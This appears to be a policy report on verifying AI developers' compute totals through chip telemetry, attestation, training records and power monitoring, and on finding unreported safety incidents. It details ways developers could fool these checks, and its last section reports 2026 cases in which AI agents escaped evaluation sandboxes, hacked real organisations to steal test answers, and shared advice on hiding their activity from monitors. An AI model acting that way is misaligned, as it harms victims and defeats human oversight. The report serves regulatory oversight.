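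They then disguised training as other work in 20 different ways, testing the classifier each time on a disguise it hadn't seen. Accuracy averaged 92.2% across a set that included disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier. On the hardest cases it ranged from 43% to 87%, so the classifier missed more than half of the runs with the best disguise. These results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. The largest tests used eight chips in one machine, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

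Even a small error rate matters at that scale. The classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training runs as training. Suppose the example developer's chips spend 90% of the year serving users, and the classifier mislabels the same share of that time:

100,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 × 0.0306 ≈ 24 million chip-hours.

At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP wrongly counted as training, or a third of the threshold in the state laws. A verifier could discount many of these errors, because a real training run would show up on thousands of chips at once for days or weeks. But if the classifier consistently mistook one kind of serving for training, longer observation wouldn't correct the total.

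Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the operator's software by clamping a current sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier sorted work into training, serving and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. They also tested it on each of four ways of disguising the work, after training it on the other three. It caught each of the easier disguises at least 99% of the time, but its estimated detection rate for the hardest was between 48% and 88%. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may work less well against a new one.

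The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the same penalties applied to the example developer's main pre-training run, it would take between 24 and 57 days instead of 17. Disguising a run would therefore take substantial extra computing time, but a developer with spare chips might still be able to do it. Someone would also have to install and guard the sensor. The experiment covered one chip and models of no more than 21 billion parameters, while the example developer's model has 200 billion active parameters.

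Even a perfect classifier wouldn't produce the legal total, because the law and the hardware divide the work differently.

| Work by the example developer | FLOP | Pattern in the readings | Counted by the European Commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10^25 | Training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 | Serving while the model writes answers, training while it learns from them | Yes |
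| Synthetic-data generation | 2.0 × 10^25 | Serving | Yes |
| Abandoned runs | 4.0 × 10^25 | Training | No |

If half of the reinforcement-learning compute goes to generating answers, the classifier would label 6.0 + 1.25 + 4.0 = 11.25 × 10^25 FLOP as training. The European total is 10.5 × 10^25. The figures differ by only 7%, largely by coincidence, because the classifier omits 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP that belong in the European total and includes 4.0 × 10^25 that don't. To categorize each job correctly, a verifier still needs the developer's records and a way to tie them to the chips.

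### What current chips support

Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin data-centre chips, but it supports remote attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service therefore can't verify the identity of Hopper chips, which made up more than half of the 7 million chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025.

Most of Nvidia's customers don't seem to use the software anyway. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it now monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million sold by October 2025, and Nvidia has sold many more since.

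On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency behind the stalled American reporting rule, can audit the records. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia didn't give a start date or specify which chips the requirement covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement also doesn't apply to American cloud companies, or to developers that run their own chips in the United States, so it will do little to check the reports that California, New York and Illinois require.

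Confidential computing is a mode that encrypts data while a chip is working on it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Remote attestation can then cover the protected software as well as the chip's firmware, which brings it closer to showing what the chip is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that GPUs couldn't yet use the mode for work spread across several chips, which a frontier training run requires, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The mode is optional, and it is unclear how often frontier developers switch it on.

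These features have had some outside security testing. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* describes the H100's validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a four-level government standard for cryptographic hardware. Level 2 requires that physical tampering leave visible signs, but not that the device detect it and respond.

**Location checks.** A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within 100 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area further. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It probably couldn't tell xAI's two data centres in Memphis apart, but it could show that a chip the developer reported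 as being in Tennessee was in Malaysia. It can't show who is using the chip, which matters because developers rent so much of their computing.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced American chips to China. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and the department has up to a year after enactment to require it.

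That mechanism doesn't have to be inside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, certifications by companies and location signals as alternatives. An early draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would allow certifications from an American company only if the department found that the company kept the chips under continuous, secure control. Even then, a regulator would again rely largely on a company's word.

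Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects to the "periodic" inspections in the committee's text because anyone who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and surprise visits helped make the back-checks in Gujarat effective.

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators expected to add the bill, along with two other chip bills, to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

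Nvidia's position has also changed. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

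Bloomberg described the November announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but said no company could stop it alone.

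If the Act passes, many more chips could report their location. But it covers only exports, so it wouldn't apply to chips that an American developer keeps in the United States. It also wouldn't require chips to record how much training they had done, so a state or federal regulator that wanted such records would need a separate rule.

### Back doors, secrets and lost sales

Supporters of hardware checks want evidence that doesn't depend on the word of the company using the chips. They also argue that better tracking would let the United States export more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without location checks the government must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese alternatives, and looser rules that allow smuggling.

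Critics worry that any feature that gives outsiders access to a chip could also let in a hacker or a foreign government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says in response that the bill may not be read as requiring anything that hinders how a chip works, such as a kill switch. This answers the objection to a mandatory kill switch, but a location system can still have a security flaw.

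More ambitious designs would include the kind of controls critics fear. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks claims about how the chip is used. They suggest this processor could block the chip from operating if it didn't receive regular firmware updates, for example every three months. A regulator that only wants to verify compute reports doesn't need that power, and separating measurement from control would make the system easier for developers and foreign buyers to accept.

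Detailed readings can also leak far more than whether a model is training. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which others recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals from hardware. A verifier could limit the risk by collecting only coarse readings, or by having the hardware report only that a run stayed below a certain number of FLOP. Petrie and colleagues' design would allow the second without revealing the exact total. But a regulator that receives only a yes or no can't recalculate the total if it later changes its counting rule, so the detailed records should stay somewhere secure.

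The effect on foreign sales is uncertain. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and potential back doors, according to Vietnam Star. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports Beijing's objections to the three chip bills. But Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the greater risk is probably that buyers elsewhere will distrust the chips. Industry groups have warned of lost sales abroad, though *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which technology companies strongly dispute this. One American supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval to buy chips. Buyers have good reason to accept tracking if they would otherwise get no chips, but may not if they have a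 choice of suppliers.

### Trusting the chip maker and the owner

Remote attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker. For its own chips, Nvidia issues the certificates, writes the firmware, decides which measurements are correct and runs the service that checks them. This makes Nvidia the root of trust, meaning every other check depends on it. Nvidia also sells chips to the developers being checked and has invested in some of them, including OpenAI.

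A regulator could reduce this dependence by running the comparison itself and having an independent laboratory examine the firmware. It would still rely on Nvidia's certificates and on the hardware matching its published design. Baker and colleagues say untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for checks built into chips, and call for research into comparing scans of finished chips with their designs. They also suggest separate monitoring devices, which could be fitted to existing chips and would need less cooperation from the chip maker. Relying on a few approved chip makers could strengthen companies that already dominate the market.

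The problem is worse when the developer designs its own chips, as Google and Amazon do. If Google issued the certificates for chips that trained Google's models, trusting a signed reply would mean trusting the company under inspection. An outside body would have to control the certificates or supervise the factory where the keys go into the chips.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections like these. This matters more for verification than for ordinary security, because a developer that owns the machines can work on them in private for as long as it likes. A signed reply is therefore stronger evidence when the developer rents its chips from an independent cloud provider that controls access to the building. If the developer owns the chips, the regulator should also require seals on the equipment and inspect it without warning. Petrie and colleagues' tamper-proof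 case would erase the chip's secret key if someone tried to open it, but nobody has yet shown that such a case could withstand a well-funded owner.

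## Reconciling declared workloads with total chip time

Remote attestation doesn't measure a chip's work, so a verifier checking a compute total also needs records that tie each chip's time to a job. The time recorded for all the jobs then has to add up to the total chip time.

### Weight fingerprints and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tie chips to training runs. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory, and they change with every step. Their values depend on everything that has happened in the run so far, so a copy of them identifies both the run and the point it had reached. The scheme has five steps:

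1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the weights to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash of them, the fingerprint, and keeps it where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a training record for every run. The record contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints.
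3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the training record that leads to those weights.
5. The verifier recomputes a few segments of the record, starting from one checkpoint and confirming that training on the stated data leads to the next.

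The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand.

The scheme needs few inspections. Shavit calculates that if the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, inspecting about 60 of an owner's 100,000 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. However, the calculation only covers runs that reach twice the limit. To catch runs that reach 10^26 FLOP, the inspectors would have to set the limit at half that, and the same formula then gives about 150 chips a year.

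A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. A regulator would need an exception for runs that openly build on an earlier model, and would add the earlier model's compute to the new run's total.

This is a design, not a working system. Chips already in use may lack the security features it needs. Shavit also had no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt.

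### Proving which data trained the model

The scheme fails if a developer can forge a training record, for example by leaving out some of the data. Compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so omitting a third of the tokens from the record hides a third of the compute.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed two defences in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In the first, the developer hashes its dataset and uses the hash to set both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document changes the whole order, so the developer can't construct a false dataset that leads to weights it already has.

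The other defence relies on the fact that, for a while, a model does slightly better on text it has just been trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. The verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the developer says it was trained on just before, and the effect will be missing if the developer invented the checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues tried to fool these tests using GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, made up checkpoints, and claimed more data than they had used. The tests detected all three. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For the example developer's pre-training, that would be about 540,000 chip-hours, or $1.1 million at $2 per chip-hour.

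Secretly adding data is the most important attack to catch when verifying a compute total. The memorisation test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't have the extra text, but recomputing the affected segment reveals it. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected, because the verifier might not recompute those segments. That gap is tolerable for compute, since 5% more data in one of 18 segments adds less than 0.3% to the total.

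The protocol has a more serious gap for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data during the run, so the developer has no finished dataset to hash in advance. The example developer used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, enough to determine whether its model passes 10^26 FLOP on the European count. Its pre-training run is also about nine million times larger than the GPT-2 run, so tests calibrated on GPT-2 may not work unchanged at that scale.

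### Workload receipts

Petrie and colleagues propose attaching an extra processor to each AI chip to issue workload receipts, which are signed statements of what data the chip processed, how, and with how many FLOP. When a chip passes a result to another chip, the receipt would go with it. The finished weights would then come with a total FLOP count that a verifier could trace back to the random initial weights.

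The receipts must also show where each part of the work came from. Otherwise, if the developer merged two versions of a model, adding up the receipts for both versions would count their shared pre-training twice.

Petrie and colleagues call these mechanisms rough sketches. One unsolved problem is that a developer could do some of the work on other chips and bring in the results as "data", which the receipts would record as having used no compute.

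Baker and colleagues point to a simpler version, open-source software that issues a limited certificate of how a model was produced. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe similar work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. Software is the quickest option but depends on whatever security the chips already have. Building the extra processor into new chips would be safer, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to replace older ones at the frontier. Devices added to existing chips could arrive sooner.

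Cloud providers can keep a cruder record of how rented chips are used without new hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's total FLOP from allocation logs and bills, and report it to the Commerce Department or an accredited auditor twice a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers already collect most of this information for billing.

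### The chip-hour balance

Receipts can show that declared work took place, but a developer could withhold some of them. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier checks that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done.

The example developer's fleet has 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a busy chip-hour yields

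3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, including abandoned runs | 101 | 1.45 × 10^26 | Training records, partly recomputed |
| Serving customers | 500 | 7.2 × 10^26 | Prompts and answers, partly recomputed |
| Other research | 150 | 2.16 × 10^26 | List of runs, with the source of each one's starting weights |
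| Idle | 75 | None | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 50 | 7.2 × 10^25 if busy | None |
| **Total** | **876** | | |

The chips could have performed 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the unexplained hours, more than the 6.0 × 10^25 that the developer declared for pre-training. There may be an innocent reason, such as broken chips that were never logged as idle, but the developer should have to find it.

The tolerance for unexplained chip-hours should depend on the size of model a regulator cares about. Applying the 5% materiality level from emissions reporting to the whole fleet would excuse 43.8 million chip-hours, or 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a second pre-training run. To keep the hidden amount below 5% of this model's 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP, declared hours would have to match total chip time to within about 0.6%. With ten times as many chips, even a 0.6% tolerance could hide another pre-training run.

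Even if the declared workloads account for all the chip time, they could still hide a frontier model. The line for other research contains 2.16 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the threshold in the state laws. If that compute went to thousands of small experiments, perhaps no law applies to any of them, but it could also have gone to one large model listed under an unremarkable name. Weight fingerprints would help because they can show that several "experiments" were stages of the same run.

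The balance also depends on utilisation. If the developer reports 40% utilisation when serving customers but achieves 44%, the work takes 455 million chip-hours instead of 500 million. The developer can use the other 45 million for something else, and the declared workloads will still add up to the total chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a high utilisation, so that any extra hours count as unexplained. But if the verifier assumes 44% and an honest developer achieves only 40%, 45 million legitimately used chip-hours will look suspicious. Timing a sample of the work on the developer's own machines would probably settle most such disputes.

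Baker and colleagues also consider estimating the number of operations from the chips' power draw, or checking that the pattern of power use fits the declared job. They accept that any method based on outside sensors will leave sizeable margins of error. Power meters alone are therefore unlikely to achieve a balance to within 0.6%, which is a goal for receipts or very good logs.

### Recomputing a random sample

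The developer could close the gap by labelling the missing 50 million chip-hours as serving. The serving total would then be 550 million chip-hours, of which 9% are falsely labelled. If the verifier picks 32 of those chip-hours at random, it has a 95% chance of including at least one that is falsely labelled.

For each chip-hour, the developer has to produce the prompts and the model's answers. Serving takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this model, so one chip-hour should correspond to about 3.6 million tokens. The verifier runs the model on the same prompts and compares the answers. A training job does not produce such text. The developer must send the regulator hashes of its records before the verifier chooses which 32 hours to check, because otherwise it could produce convincing text for just those hours.

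The same computation can give different results because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the answer. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips working in parallel often add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and in training the small differences build up from step to step.

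The verifier has to measure how far the recomputed result is from the reported one. For a training segment, Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the recomputed and reported weights by the average distance the two sets moved from the starting checkpoint. Rounding could explain a small ratio. In their GPT-2 tests, secretly adding data produced a larger gap than repeating an honest run.

Serving is easier to reproduce exactly. Baker and colleagues recommend recording the random numbers used to choose each word, rerunning requests in their original groups, and using whole-number arithmetic, which avoids most rounding. The grouping matters because in some sparse models one user's answer can depend on which other requests the chips are handling at the same time.

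A developer could pad its declared workload, because matching outputs prove only that it could produce them, not that it did all the computation it declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could claim to have run the same job twice, or declare code with calculations whose results are never used and then skip them. They consider the unused calculations the harder problem, though a search for duplicates should catch the repeated job.

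### What it costs, and how to protect secrets

Rerunning 32 chip-hours of serving would cost about $64 at $2 per chip-hour. Training segments are much bigger. If the developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints during pre-training, rerunning the segment between two consecutive checkpoints would take about 41,700 chip-hours and cost about $83,000. A verifier with 1,000 similar chips would need almost two days per segment.

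Saving fingerprints can slow a training run. Shavit's calculation assumes that each chip saves one every ten days. Across 100,000 chips, that is 10,000 a day, or about one every nine seconds, and in a large run the other chips may have to wait each time. Saving them a tenth as often would reduce the interruptions but raise the number of inspections from about 150 a year to about 560.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text a model handles adds around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the text includes customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the text after a few days, letting large customers keep their own records, or having the verifier choose a random sample from the hashes so that the developer stores only the text in that sample.

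Training records are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Shavit proposes checking them in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its records. Later, the developer loads the data and weights into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments of training and releases only the result. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the machines so that the developer can't tamper with the test, and the developer controls what information leaves the room.

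The cluster needs chips that can reproduce the developer's work, which is a problem if the developer designs its own chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead rerun the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints much more often, so that the verifier would have to recompute only a small piece.

### Chips outside the count, and training disguised as serving

A balance covers only the chips a developer has declared. If the example developer had another 10,000 chips at an undeclared site, those chips could perform 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in a year without causing a discrepancy in the balance. Verifiers would need to use sales and electricity records to find them.

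The hardest case on declared chips is training that runs alongside genuine serving, using the chips' spare capacity. Recomputing the customers' answers doesn't reveal this training, because the answers are real. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looked for it in the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200. The verifier first records the chip doing only its declared work, and later flags anything that looks different. Unlike the classifiers in earlier studies, this method needs no examples of cheating.

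The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training that shared the chip with serving. In a continuous test where the chip switched between training and serving, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

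The monitor's weak point is the initial recordings that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed every trace of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip does during these recordings.

A cheaper method would use one meter for a whole site. The chips in a large training run work in sync, which makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of these runs.

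In small experiments, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. If the same held for the example developer's pre-training, a disguised run would take between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be much harder to hide while keeping declared workloads consistent with total chip time.

Neither kind of meter can distinguish synthetic-data generation from serving, so the verifier has to find out where the text went. Text that never left the data centre can't have gone to a customer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that a verifier could later demand the original data behind any hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.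 The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

A developer could get around this check by requesting the synthetic data through a customer account that it secretly controls, so that the text leaves the building and comes back. The verifier would then have to compare usage with payments. The example developer's synthetic data takes about 14 million chip-hours to generate, worth nearly $28 million at $2 per chip-hour. A single account that used that much and paid nothing would stand out, but the same usage spread across thousands of free accounts might not.

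## Finding incidents that were not reported

A developer's chips can perform only so much arithmetic in a year, so a verifier can ask for an account of every chip-hour, but there is no similar total to check incident reports against. A developer that reports two incidents may be very safe, may have missed ten others because nobody looked, or may have found ten others and decided that they didn't qualify. Omission is therefore the main error to look for.

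### What the laws count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

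In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that the first three categories require actual harm. Governments would hear about a disaster that killed 50 people even without a report, so reports add the least for the most harmful incidents. The fourth category covers some near misses, but a developer has to report one only if it decides that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen. Establishing either often requires an investigation.

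Excluding evaluations makes some sense, because developers test for deception all the time and would otherwise have to report every test that produced it. But the exclusion can lead to arguments about what a particular test was designed to elicit.

California law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Only California's law was in force during 2026.

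The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines serious incidents mainly by actual harm, such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice gives developers 2 days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category is the most relevant to the 2026 cases, in which AI agents broke into computers but injured nobody.

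California's count could also miss incidents that developers report elsewhere. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even one that doesn't require a report to California. No such federal rule exists yet, but if one is adopted, the state should ask for copies of the reports made under it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

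On 16 July 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied its packages and worked their way to an online machine. They then broke into Hugging Face's database to steal the answers to the test.

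Security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face had both noticed something wrong, and Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs, and it published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. One model guessed weak points in a real company's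 systems and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar problem on 28 July after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In a technical report quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

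On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had used the wiki to exchange advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. They stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone at the company knew.

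Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported on 9 September that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites. Two weeks later Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, alleged further attacks on Australian government sites, a company and a university. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, says Transluce found strong evidence of such activity as early as March, and some evidence that it continued into mid-September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. On the day of Transluce's report, the Australian government said that in June the agents had entered a system holding data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September.

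### Did developers have to report them?

None of these accounts mentions a death or injury, so the first three state categories don't apply. Arnold and Llerena consider whether the Hugging Face breach fits the fourth. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every available means to finish the task. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills inside a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. But it would be difficult to show that the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. They conclude that OpenAI may well have had no duty to report it.

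Anthropic's cases look even less likely to qualify if its account is right, because Claude believed it was in an authorised exercise and did not try to deceive the company. The wiki posts come closer to the fourth category because the agents were sharing ways to hide from their monitors, but California might still struggle to prove that catastrophic risk increased. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI reported the episode to California confidentially.

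Other American laws have different gaps. A federal rule gives public companies four business days to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, according to Merken and Scarcella, but it didn't apply because neither developer was publicly traded in July. All 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data are exposed. Those laws could apply to the company an agent broke into, but not if the attack reached only software or test answers.

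Regulators opened inquiries before these questions were settled. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking into possible consumer-protection violations at both companies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can pursue a company for concealing known dangers without showing that an incident met a state's definition.

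Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the European Commission's scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

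California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for broader incident reporting and independent verification at every stage of development. The legislature would still have to act on them.

### Where missing incidents leave traces

**Victims and the public.** Hugging Face caught the attack on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI did. But the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and the Australian government said it learned of the June attack from OpenAI. A regulator that relied on complaints would have missed those last three cases. Even a victim that detects an attack may not know whose agent carried it out. On the German wiki, about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but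 a regulator can't count on a clue like that.

California has to let members of the public, including victims, report incidents. The state could make victims' reports more useful by requiring developers to file the internet addresses their test systems use. It could then match an address in a victim's logs to a developer without publishing the list.

Anthropic's incidents affected six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 299 would have had only a 1.3% chance of including any of them. A verifier should instead search the retained logs of every run for signs such as connections to outside addresses, then read the suspicious ones. The verifier should also search the logs of outside testing companies, since Anthropic's incidents all involved one.

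Anthropic searched only cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. That was a sensible place to start, but a search limited to security tests would have missed the incidents Transluce found, in which OpenAI's agents turned to hacking during ordinary data-retrieval tasks.

Logs can also be incomplete or too large to read. METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face breach using about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. This material was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and was so extensive that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". A verifier that also uses AI to analyze logs should plant some known incidents in them and measure how many the AI finds.

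**Internal tickets.** Engineers usually open a ticket when an alarm goes off and record their decision in it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity at OpenAI. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A verifier can start from tickets like this one and ask why each did or didn't lead to a report.

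Tickets also show when the reporting period began. If the June activity had qualified as an incident and the alert counted as discovery, California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July. If the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, it would have ended on 4 August. The law should say that the period begins when staff learn the relevant facts, even if nobody has yet decided whether they count as an incident. Otherwise a company can report later by postponing that decision.

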